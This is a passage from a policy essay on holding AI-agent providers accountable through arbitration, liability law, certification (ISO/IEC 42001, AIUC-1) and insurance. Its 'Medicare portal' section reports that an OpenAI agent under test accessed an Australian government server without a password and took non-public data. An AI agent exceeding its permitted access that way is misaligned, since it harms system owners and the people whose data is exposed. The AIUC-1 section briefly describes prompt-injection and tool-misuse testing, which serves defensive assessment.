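- the award is not yet binding, or a court in the country where the arbitrator made it has set it aside.

The judge may also refuse without being asked, if local law doesn't allow arbitration of that kind of dispute or if enforcement would violate the country's public policy. Courts usually read the public policy exception narrowly. A US appeals court limited it in 1974 to violations of the "most basic notions of morality and justice". The EU's highest court read it more broadly in *Eco Swiss* (1999), treating EU competition law as public policy. Whether the AI Act's duties have the same status is unsettled. Even if they do, the exception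 only lets a court block an award, not add a logging duty that the arbitrator never imposed or raise the €24,000.

Most losing parties seem to pay without going this far. In a 2008 survey of company lawyers by Queen Mary University of London and the accounting firm PwC, 84% said the loser complied voluntarily in more than three-quarters of their cases. When the loser resists, courts usually enforce the award. Albert Jan van den Berg, a Dutch scholar who edited reports of court decisions on the treaty for decades, estimated that judges refused enforcement in about one in ten reported cases. Both figures are old and come from large commercial disputes. Even with an enforceable award, a winner may be unable to collect because the loser has no money.

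Court judgments are harder to enforce abroad than arbitral awards. EU countries enforce each other's judgments with few obstacles, but no worldwide treaty on judgments matches the New York Convention. A 2005 Hague convention covers about 38 countries and applies only to business disputes in which the parties chose a court by agreement. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it. A broader Hague convention took effect in 2023 with far fewer members than the New York Convention.

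The difference would matter if the nurses sued the agency in Nairobi and won. Unless a treaty applied, they would have to bring a new case in the Netherlands. Dutch judges have normally adopted fair foreign judgments since a Supreme Court ruling in 2014, but the nurses would do better to sue there from the start, because Dutch courts must hear claims against companies based in the country.

### What outsiders learn from an award

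The treaty makes a contract's promises enforceable in most of the world, so it helps any accountability rule written into a contract. But enforcing a rule against one company doesn't necessarily spread it to others. Every company in the same position can learn from a published court judgment, which may also bind later courts, while an arbitrator's award binds only the parties, sets no precedent, and usually stays private. If fifty customers of the Canadian company each won an award over missing logs, the next customer with the same complaint might not know about any of them.

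*Artificial Intelligence Disputes Clause and Rules* (2024), from the large American arbitration provider JAMS, took effect in June 2024. It covers any AI-related dispute that JAMS administers, unless other rules apply, and defines AI as a machine-based system that can complete tasks "that would otherwise require cognition". JAMS, the arbitrator, the parties and their lawyers must all keep the hearing and the award confidential. The main exceptions are for court proceedings about the award and for disclosures the law requires.

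The rules protect the technology even more strictly. A company that has to produce its model, software or training data shows them only to experts, in a secure environment that the company sets up, and the experts may not take anything away. If both sides ask, the arbitrator appoints the expert, who reports on the arbitrator's questions. Trade secrets are a fair reason for these limits, and a company that trusts the limits may hand over more. But nobody outside the case, including the provider's other customers, learns what was wrong with the agent.

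The procedure has advantages for the two companies in the dispute. JAMS can usually appoint an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours, and that arbitrator could order a provider to suspend an agent that was still sending letters. The default timetable allows 75 days for collecting evidence from witnesses to the events, up to 60 more days before the hearing starts, and 30 days after the hearing closes to issue the award. A case could therefore finish about six months after the first procedural conference, though the arbitrator can extend most of these limits.

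Missing logs are a harder problem. If a vendor refuses to hand over its logs, an arbitrator may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the logs would have hurt the vendor's case. But a vendor that never kept logs has not broken JAMS's rules. The rules also excuse parties from producing most metadata, the data that describes a file, unless the other side shows a compelling need. A vendor might argue that this exemption covers the timestamps and version records that show which model made a mistake. A customer that wants those records should name them in the contract.

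An arbitrator would need such records to answer the questions in the American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* (2026), which summarises a paper by the association's president and the head of Integra Ledger, the company behind the Legal Context Protocol. The questions are who is behind an agent's action, whom they were acting for, what the parties agreed, and how far the agent's authority went. All of them concern the people who made the deal, and none covers harm to anyone else.

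No arbitration over an AI agent's mistake appears to have become public. Since arbitration rules keep cases secret, there may have been none or dozens. California requires arbitration providers to publish the results of consumer cases, including the company's name and the amount awarded. But providers classify disputes under broad headings such as "goods" or "employment", so the data wouldn't distinguish a claim about an AI booking agent from any other complaint about a holiday.

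### Ways to open it up

Supporters of arbitration can answer that it need not be secret. The rules are public, so a company can see what a tribunal will expect of it. The International Chamber of Commerce, one of the largest providers, may publish awards made since 2019 once two years have passed, unless a party objects. When the losing party resists enforcement, the dispute goes to court and some of the facts become public. UNCITRAL publishes summaries of such court decisions on the New York Convention.

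Contracts can also give outsiders access to arbitration. In England, a 1999 statute allows someone who isn't a party to a contract to enforce a term written for their benefit, and to use the contract's arbitration clause to do so. JAMS lets an outsider ask to join a case, though the arbitrator decides whether to allow it. Two sides can also agree to arbitrate after the harm has occurred. The nurses could sign such an agreement with the agency, but the agency has little reason to offer one unless it fears court more than arbitration.

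Internet domain names provide a working example. Since 1999, ICANN has required everyone who registers a name under .com and similar endings to accept a complaints procedure. A trademark owner who has no contract with the registrant can file a complaint, and an independent panel decides whether the registrant took the name in bad faith. The panels publish their decisions, and later panels usually follow them, so a body of rules has developed without a statute. The procedure isn't strictly arbitration, since either side can still go to court. The panel can't award money. It can only cancel or transfer the name, which works because the registrar controls the name.

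A marketplace or payment network could do something similar for AI agents by accepting complaints from anyone an agent has harmed and shutting out agents whose owners ignore a ruling. That would quickly give outsiders a forum in every country where the network operates. But job applicants lack the money and organisation that got trademark owners their forum.

### The Bangladesh Accord

The strongest evidence that arbitration can protect people outside the contract comes from clothing factories. On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building that housed garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Three weeks later, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) describes the agreement and the cases that followed. Judith Levine was the tribunal's secretary in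 those cases, so she knows them well and has a stake in how they look.

More than 200 companies from over 20 countries eventually signed. They bought from about 1,600 factories that employed some two million people. The factories did not sign, but each brand agreed to make its suppliers accept inspections, and the duties were heaviest for the factories that made most of its clothes. If the independent safety inspector found cracked floors or overloaded columns, the brand had to make the factory repair them and agree to prices and other terms that let the factory afford the repairs. The organisers published the inspection reports and named factories that were slow to act.

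A committee of brands and unions, with a chair from the International Labour Organization, heard disputes. Either side could appeal to binding arbitration, and the arbitration clause provided for awards to be enforced in the losing company's home country under the New York Convention.

Two Swiss-based union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, used the clause in July and October 2016. They accused two brands of failing to make their suppliers finish repairs on time and of failing to agree terms that would make the repairs affordable. They asked for hazard pay for workers and for the brands to set aside repair money for hundreds of factories.

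Both cases went to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, an intergovernmental organisation that administers arbitrations. Setting them up was slow because the clause didn't say where the arbitration would take place, who would appoint the presiding arbitrator if the sides disagreed, or which law governed the Accord. The unions argued for Dutch law and the brands for Bangladeshi law. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018), the tribunal had no president until February 2017, almost seven months after the first claim. The unions also had to pay an initial deposit of €150,000 to cover their half of both cases, which few injured workers could have raised.

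The brands then argued that the tribunal could not hear the claims because the committee had split without reaching a majority, leaving no decision to appeal. Dzida, Staes Polet and colleagues, in *Update on Bangladesh Accord and Landmark Arbitration Rulings*, explain that the tribunal rejected this argument in September 2017 and treated the deadlock as a decision. Otherwise the brands' representatives could have blocked any claim by voting against it.

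The unions also wanted the tribunal to publish the brands' names and the case documents, while the brands wanted even the existence of the cases kept confidential. In the same ruling, the tribunal found a "genuine public interest in the Accord" but noted that the agreement protected information linking brands to factories. It therefore made the existence and progress of the cases public and kept the brands anonymous. The sides agreed on a procedure for publishing edited versions of its orders, so outsiders can now read its reasoning, but workers still can't learn from these documents which companies the unions accused.

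Both brands settled before the tribunal ruled on whether they had broken the Accord, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, two months before the hearing. The unions put the second settlement at $2.3 million, with $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest for a fund to support workers. The tribunal closed both cases on 17 July 2018, a little over two years after the first claim, once the brands had met the settlement conditions. Later tribunals can draw on the ruling that unions can bring such claims, but they have no finding on the brands' duties.

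Companies kept signing after the settlements. A new version of the Accord took effect in 2018, and over 180 brands had signed it within months. It specified Dutch law, The Hague and the Permanent Court of Arbitration for disputes, which filled most of the gaps that had slowed the first cases. It also required factories to pay severance if they closed or moved for safety reasons. The programme later became an International Accord and expanded to Pakistan in 2023.

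### Whether the clause fixed the factories

By the Accord's own count, factories had repaired about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections by mid-2018, and more than 90% a few years later. These repairs are much stronger evidence than signatures or certificates, but they don't show that arbitration was responsible.

Walmart, Gap and other North American companies refused to sign the Accord and set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no right to bring claims against them. In 2018 the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of repairs. This suggests that a large buyer's threat to take its orders elsewhere can get safety repairs made whether or not a union can sue. It doesn't prove that the Alliance did better than the Accord, because the two schemes inspected different factories and counted their own results. Factories that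 supplied neither group, which the government inspected, fell far behind on repairs.

Arbitration probably mattered most when a brand was tempted to break its promise. The unions got money for repairs from two companies that denied violating the agreement, and the Alliance's workers had no equivalent claim.

Four features of the Accord made such a claim possible. The unions were parties, with their own lawyers and money. The clause was binding, unlike the voluntary codes that brands had used before. The brands had to make the repairs affordable, so a factory couldn't use lack of money as an excuse. And more than a thousand people had just died, so refusing to sign would have damaged a company's reputation.

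AI contracts resemble the Bangladesh Accord in having a binding arbitration clause, but in little else. The Dutch agency can take its provider to arbitration, but no nurses' union has a role in their contract. Little money is available to fix problems, because providers cap their liability at the fees they receive and many insurers exclude AI agents. No accident involving an agent has yet had an effect like that of the Rana Plaza collapse.

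Buyers also have less bargaining power in AI. A handful of famous brands bought from thousands of small factories, and a factory that refused repairs could lose all of them as customers. By contrast, thousands of small firms buy from three main suppliers of AI models, so a recruitment agency has little leverage when it threatens to leave one. An inspector can also check a repaired column once and expect it to hold, whereas an AI agent may behave differently after its next update.

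An agreement modelled on the Accord would be easier to reach in an industry with large buyers and organised workers. Hospital groups that recruit nurses abroad could sign one with an international nurses' federation, promising to keep logs, to have a person check every rejection and to pay for mistakes. The federation could then bring claims for nurses who never saw the contract. EU law already lets approved organisations bring similar claims for consumers over breaches of the AI Act, but job applicants are usually not consumers, so the nurses would have to rely on the agreement.

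### The Medicare portal

All of this depends on a signed agreement, and there was none in the Australian case described at the start. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's statistics portal, had not bought an agent from OpenAI or agreed to take part in a test. Its website contained figures that the agent was looking for.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in Australia's parliament. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, the agent turned to the Medicare portal. It found a way to run instructions on the server without a password and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI learned of this only later, when its security team reviewed billions of test and training runs.

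The company sent its warning to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed it nearly 36 hours later in a daily check and took four more days to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email, so some of the delay was the government's. A contract with a named contact and a 48-hour deadline would have shortened both the company's delay and the government's, but companies don't sign contracts with every organisation whose website their agents might visit.

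Stone points out that, to clean up, officials had to verify what the agent had done and call in Australia's signals intelligence agency, and nobody he asked could say how much staff time that took. OpenAI held almost all the evidence. It offered to share supporting material, but no agreement required it to, and a victim that depends on the other side's records can't easily check them. Stone argues that disclosure must become a legal duty.

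Criminal law is hard to apply to this case. A lawyer told Information Age that the obvious offence, unauthorised access to restricted data, requires intention or knowledge, which an AI agent can't legally have. A prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI had that intention or knowledge, and the company says it did not intend what happened.

The Australian government now wants to change the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In November it announced a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks. It also accepted a review's 18 recommendations, one of which suggests a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent, so prosecutors would not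 need to prove what the agent or its makers intended. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

The national standards that would contain the new duties are due in 2027, about a year or more after the breach. That is slow for the agency that cleaned up after it, but the standards are the only route so far that would bind a company that had not agreed to anything. An arbitrator could only have helped Services Australia by asking OpenAI to consent.

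### Three routes through the law

Courts and tribunals have started to apply existing laws to automated systems. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) began when Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and it refused the refund. Before British Columbia's online small-claims tribunal, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline negligent for giving wrong information on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

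Moffatt was a customer, so the ruling doesn't solve the third-party problem. It also doesn't bind other courts. But the tribunal published its reasons, and lawyers around the world now cite a dispute over a few hundred dollars as a warning to companies that blame their software. If the award had been confidential, nobody outside the case would have learned from it. Moffatt won partly because he had kept a screenshot of the conversation, and outsiders harmed by an agent rarely have such a record.

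*Mobley v. Workday* goes further, because the applicant is suing the software vendor rather than the employers that rejected him. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says employers using Workday's screening tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs. The judge let him argue that Workday was the employers' legal agent, partly because employers could otherwise escape the law by handing screening to a vendor. Her rulings did not decide whether the tools discriminate.

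Being outside the contract is sometimes an advantage. Mobley has not agreed to arbitrate with those employers, so he can sue in open court and seek to represent others. But the Kenyan nurses could not bring the same claim, because American employment law wouldn't cover jobs in the Netherlands offered by a Dutch agency.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closest to a general right for people who aren't party to a contract. Member states must apply it to products sold or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If the maker is outside the EU, the claimant can pursue the importer or the maker's European representative.

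Suppose an agent that manages prescriptions orders the wrong dose and a patient in Rotterdam falls ill. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the Canadian maker to disclose its logs. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court may also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive forbids the maker from disclaiming or capping this liability by contract. These evidence rules resemble those of the abandoned AI Liability Directive, and they apply even if the maker has never dealt with the patient.

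The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination, or lost wages that don't result from such harm. Only individuals can claim, so a government agency in Services Australia's position could not. If the prescription agent had made the patient ill in Nairobi, she would probably have had to rely on Kenyan law.

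The directive would not help the forty nurses, because they lost jobs and were not physically hurt. The GDPR might, because it restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone and generally requires the company to let that person contest the decision and have a human review it. If the agency let its agent withdraw the offers without those safeguards, the nurses could claim compensation for the resulting loss, and the agency would have to prove that it was not responsible. The nurses would still have to bring the claim, probably in the Netherlands, and show that a person reading their licences would have kept the offers open.

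## Whether certification changes what companies do

Lawsuits and arbitration begin after an agent has done harm. Certification is supposed to work earlier, because a company has to improve its practices to get the certificate and keep them up for the next audit. Researchers have decades of evidence, mostly from factories, on whether companies do this. They have most closely studied ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO 14001, on environmental management. Both are management-system standards, like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI.

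### Why exporters signed up

ISO published ISO 14001 in 1996. Few laws required it, but large buyers did. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get certified within a few years, so a parts maker in Mexico or Thailand had to comply to keep the two companies as customers.

*Racing to the Bottom?* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) tested whether trade spread the environmental management standard ISO 14001 from importing countries to exporting ones, using data from 108 countries over seven years. Trade encouraged companies to get certified if their country's main export markets had already adopted the standard. A country that sold mostly to Japan, where certificates were common, was therefore under more pressure than one that sold mostly to the United States, where they were rarer. Critics of globalisation had feared that countries would weaken environmental protection to win exports.

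*Investing Up* (2007), by the same authors, found a similar pattern for foreign investment. Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002) studied the spread of certificates in the ISO 9000 family, which includes ISO 9001, in 85 countries. They found that governments and multinational companies pushed firms to get certified, and that countries with close trading ties influenced each other.

These results support Mueller and Yoo's claim that a private rule can cross borders without a treaty. But the rule spreads through supply chains, so it reaches companies whose customers insist on it. A private hospital in Nairobi that treats local patients has no foreign buyer to satisfy. Buyers also have limited reason to care what a supplier does after it is certified, since they aren't exposed to the air pollution from its factory.

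The hospital could still benefit if the Dutch recruitment agency required its Canadian provider to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because running a second management system would cost the provider extra. But the provider can limit the certificate's scope to its European business.

### What certified companies did differently

Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certificates, so better behavior among certified companies does not by itself show that certification changed what they do. Researchers have to separate the effect of the certificate from existing differences between companies that seek one and companies that don't.

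In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American industrial facilities. They modelled which facilities joined ISO 14001, then estimated the effect of joining on compliance with government regulations, and found that it improved compliance. They suggested that the certificate's good reputation rewarded facilities for steps they would not have taken on their own. The result is encouraging for private rules, but it comes from a country with inspectors and fines, and the improvement was in obeying public law.

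Evidence from other countries is more mixed. When Potoski and Prakash compared countries in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they linked wider use of the standard to lower sulphur dioxide emissions but found no matching fall in water pollution. In *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014), they found that the standard's effect depends on how strict a country's own environmental regulation is, because firms choose strategically where to direct their efforts. ISO/IEC 42001 may likewise have different effects in the Netherlands, where the AI Act applies, and in Kenya, which has no AI statute.

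In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel matched Californian companies that adopted the ISO 9001 quality standard with similar ones that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors among them grew faster in sales, jobs and pay. Some of these gains may reflect new orders, since companies often get certified to win contracts, which would make them grow even if the standard changed nothing else. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is about satisfying customers, so it is not surprising that it did more for customers and owners than for worker safety.

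An average can also hide large differences between certified companies. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann asked American facilities certified to ISO 14001 how thoroughly they applied the standard in their daily work, and compared the answers with environmental performance. Facilities that applied it thoroughly performed better than those that did not, although all had passed an audit against the same standard. They call this gap between certificate and practice "decoupling", which is close to what Edelman called symbolic compliance.

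Christmann and Glen Taylor had earlier studied why some certified companies follow a standard in practice and others only on paper. Their 2006 survey of ISO 9000-certified firms in China found that how seriously a firm applied the standard varied with what its customers wanted, how closely they monitored it, and whether it expected them to punish lapses. A recruitment agency that files its provider's certificate and never follows up should therefore expect weaker compliance than one that reads the audit report and threatens to leave over lapses.

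### Changing who pays the auditor

An auditor is supposed to catch companies that do not do what they have certified, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors.

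Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The regulator could close a plant that submitted no audit and cut off its water and electricity, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its licence. But plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Taking the readings properly cost more than that, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

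All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part in the experiment, which lasted two years. Half of them, chosen at random, continued as before. The other half had a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of measuring, plus a small profit;
- an independent technical agency returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
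- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these "back-checks".

The researchers also rechecked some of the plants in the old system and found that 29% of audits there reported a reading below the legal limit when the true reading was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file a false report of this kind. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more honestly on the plants where the new rules applied. The false reports therefore came more from the way plants hired and paid auditors than from a few dishonest audit firms.

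About six months after the last audit, a separate survey measured pollution at every plant. Pollution had fallen by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the reformed group, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. If the readings followed a bell curve, the average reformed plant would have been cleaner than about 58% of the plants outside that group. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

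The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they have some separate evidence that the second year's accuracy pay helped. They also warn that the result may not apply to other industries or countries. The experiment is still better evidence than any comparison of certified and uncertified companies, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. The plants reduced their pollution only because a regulator was ready to use the more accurate reports, and a voluntary certificate has no such regulator behind it unless a law provides one.

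In 2015 the Gujarat regulator began assigning auditors at random. American plans for AI auditing mostly keep the older arrangement, and AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the independent verification organisations that certify them. Connecticut's 2026 AI law, for example, lets the state approve up to five such organisations in a pilot scheme, and their certificates will help companies in court.

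### The fire at Ali Enterprises

Ali Enterprises, a Karachi factory that made jeans for the German discount chain KiK, shows how badly an audit can fail. In August 2012 it received a certificate for SA8000, a private standard on working conditions, including health and safety. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire killed more than 250 workers. Locked exits and barred windows trapped many of them.

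In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. Arson would explain the fire but not the locked exits, which an SA8000 inspector should look for. The factory had been certified only weeks before the fire, so it is very unlikely to have met the standard in August and fallen far short of it by September.

RINA, the Italian certification body that issued the certificate, was itself accredited by a body connected with the standard's owner. A Pakistani subcontractor did the inspection. Each organisation in the chain could rely on the one below it, and KiK could rely on all of them without sending anyone to check the doors.

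The certificate did little to help the victims get compensation. KiK agreed in 2016 to pay more than $5 million after talks led by the International Labour Organization. When a survivor and relatives of the dead sued the company in Dortmund, the court applied Pakistani law and dismissed the case in 2019 because they had sued too late. RINA took part in mediation over a complaint about its role but declined to sign the resulting agreement. The forty nurses could face similar problems if they sought compensation from whoever had certified the agent's provider.

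### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor looks at

The last seven of ISO/IEC 42001's ten clauses contain requirements. The company must adopt an AI policy, assess risks, provide trained staff and resources, run its AI processes as planned, review the results and correct what goes wrong. An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a vendor's guide. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

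Some controls correspond to the accountability duties. One assigns roles and responsibilities for AI within the company, another covers event logs, and a third requires a plan for telling users about incidents. The most useful one for the nurses requires the company to give people affected by a system a way to report harm. A nurse could use it to tell the agency that its agent had misread her licence, but the control doesn't require the agency to pay her or report the case to a regulator.

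The standard also has a control on testing. The company chooses how it will verify that a system works and what counts as a pass, and must document both. The auditor checks that the company has done this and keeps records of the results.

This can miss errors concentrated in one group, as an invented example shows. The Canadian provider tests its agent on 1,000 nursing licences and accepts an error rate of up to 5%. The agent misreads 30 of them, or 3%, and passes. But all 30 errors are among the 50 Kenyan licences, so the agent misreads 60% of those and none of the others. The auditor could find the test plan, the result and the manager's signature all in order. A careful auditor might ask for results by country because the standard requires an assessment of effects on individuals, but the standard does not specify that breakdown.

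### How AIUC-1 tests an agent

AIUC-1, the standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is meant to fill this gap by testing the agent itself. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

A company that wants a certificate goes through four steps, which Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, says usually take four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, an audit firm that sells the assessments. If the Canadian provider applied for its recruitment agent, the process would go like this:

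1. The provider and AIUC agree which agent to assess, and AIUC compares the provider's policies and safeguards with the standard.
2. AIUC helps the provider fix the gaps, for example by rewriting a policy or adding a technical control.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with adversarial tests. These try to make it invent facts, leak data, use its tools without permission or obey instructions hidden in a document, which is known as prompt injection.
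4. An outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the provider meets the standard.

Certification most clearly changes what a company does at the second step, because a provider with no approval process or failure plan has to create one. At this step, AIUC also coaches a client that it will later test. To avoid this conflict, international rules forbid bodies that certify management systems, including those based on ISO/IEC 42001, from consulting on those systems.

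The number of tests varies widely. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, reports more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, while KPMG (2026), the American accounting firm, reports more than 900 technical tests. The certificate lasts 12 months and requires new technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which makes a customer service agent. A provider that replaces its agent's underlying model the day after a test could therefore run the new model for almost three months before AIUC tests it.

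AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the auditor collects evidence and writes the report, as Schellman (2026) explained when it became the first authorised auditor in February. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers the audit of operational controls. Sensiba (2026), a Californian accounting firm, gained full accreditation in November. According to Sensiba, auditors must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. This review goes well beyond reading policies, so a provider needs logs to pass.

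The certified agents described so far differ greatly in how much harm they could do. KPMG's certificate covers one agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews the firm's professionals and summarises what they know. A KPMG representative told the trade publication CFO Dive that the certificate "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million voice agents, which its customers use for sales, scheduling and support. Tests of the platform can't cover everything those customers instruct their agents to do. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the accounting software company BlackLine announced its certificate on 18 November and called itself the first certified company in its field. Most of these companies sell to large businesses that ask for proof of security, much as the exporters' customers wanted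 ISO 14001.

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the criteria for SOC 2, a report in which an accountant assesses how a service company protects its customers' data. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the new offering as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

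American software buyers already routinely ask for SOC 2 reports, so adding AIUC-1 to SOC 2 could spread the newer standard quickly. It could also spread SOC 2's weaknesses. The AICPA's own Journal of Accountancy has reported accountants' warnings that the push for high-volume SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity.

### One company with four jobs

The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser sets out the main objection to this arrangement in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He points out that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. It also accredits the auditors, whereas accreditation bodies outside ISO approve the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis.

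Underwriters Laboratories, which AIUC's founders cite as a model, also wrote standards, tested products and issued marks, so one organisation can do all three jobs without bad results. But Underwriters Laboratories left selling insurance policies to the insurers that supported it.

The founders see the insurance as solving the conflict. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC, Rajiv Dattani argued that insurers don't want requirements so strict that nobody would buy the cover, or too lax, because "they're the ones paying" when an agent fails. An insurer that approves a dangerous agent loses money on it, whereas a credit rating agency earned its fee whether or not a bond collapsed. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) says the price and availability of AIUC's cover depend directly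 on audit results.

That reply depends on who bears the losses. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC earns commission on policies that an insurance carrier underwrites. Why You Should Join, a newsletter promoting AIUC to job seekers, also describes a "carrier-backed policy", with limits of up to $50 million.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 certified companies each pay a $40,000 premium and AIUC keeps 15%, or $600,000, as commission. If one agent causes a $5 million loss, the carrier pays it with the remaining $3.4 million in premiums and $1.6 million of its own money, while AIUC keeps its commission for that year. AIUC would still suffer later if the carrier raised prices or ended the partnership, and some commission agreements pay less after bad years. AIUC would therefore have a real incentive to refuse risky agents, but a weaker one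 than if it paid the claims itself. The carrier's incentive would be stronger, and it could act as an outside check if it demanded its own tests.

Comparing these schemes with the Gujarat experiment shows which safeguards they lack.

| | Old system in Gujarat | Reformed system in Gujarat | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | The company | The company, from auditors AIUC has approved |
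| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The company | The company |
| What do they measure? | Pollution | Pollution | The management system | The agent's behaviour and the controls around it |
| Who checks the result? | Almost nobody | An independent agency, unannounced | Accreditation bodies check the certifier | AIUC, which also runs the tests |
| Who can punish a bad result? | The state regulator | The state regulator | The certifier, by withdrawing the certificate | AIUC, by withdrawing the certificate, and insurers |

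AIUC-1 comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to measuring what matters, but no independent body rechecks its results. Adding such a check would be fairly cheap. A body that AIUC did not control could pick a fifth of certified agents at random, run new tests on them without warning the providers, and publish how often its results differed from the certificates.

Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the provider chooses which agent, tools and data to submit, and that some safety and society requirements that call for judgement can be met with documents alone. He advises buyers to check which version the audit covered and ask for the latest quarterly results. Buyers who did so would be applying the kind of pressure that Christmann and Taylor found made certified firms in China take ISO 9000 seriously.

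Schellman said in February that more than 60 corporate security leaders belonged to the consortium behind AIUC-1, and Sensiba later put the number above 250. These leaders represent companies that buy and use agents, so they are well placed to demand protection against data leaks. The people who might get hurt have no comparable role. For example, a test of how an agent treats Kenyan nursing licences would have to come from someone who considered the nurses.

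No study appears to have compared how often certified and uncertified agents cause harm. Until one does, the case for AIUC-1 rests on its testing and on the commercial interests of insurers, many of which are trying to avoid AI altogether.

### Insurers that exclude AI

By April 2026, US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, The Information reported. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses that report and calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States. It criticizes insurers for regulating by withdrawing coverage when they could be setting standards for the companies they cover.

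Many exclusions use standard wording. The Insurance Services Office, an American company that drafts policy forms and is unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO 9001, has written clauses CG 40 47 and CG 40 48. Insurers can attach them to commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and property damage. Y Combinator's *Klaimee insures your AI agents* says these exclusions are becoming the default, but Klaimee sells AI insurance and gains if buyers believe this. Each insurer still decides whether to use the exclusions.

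Certification could become more important if general insurance policies exclude AI. While a general policy covers an AI agent without mentioning it, a company has little reason to pay for audits. Once the policy excludes AI, the company needs separate cover, and if the only insurer offering it requires an AIUC-1 certificate, the company can't insure its agent without one. ElevenLabs says it was the first company to go live with a policy based on AIUC-1 for voice agents. Cyber insurance also became a separate product after insurers had argued for years over whether older policies covered computer losses.

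But few software contracts require the vendor to carry insurance, so a small provider with no demanding customers may prefer to go without it and save the cost of the premium and the audit. The market for specialist AI cover is also still small. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. They say agents are becoming harder to insure because their capabilities are growing faster than their reliability and incidents are getting more severe.

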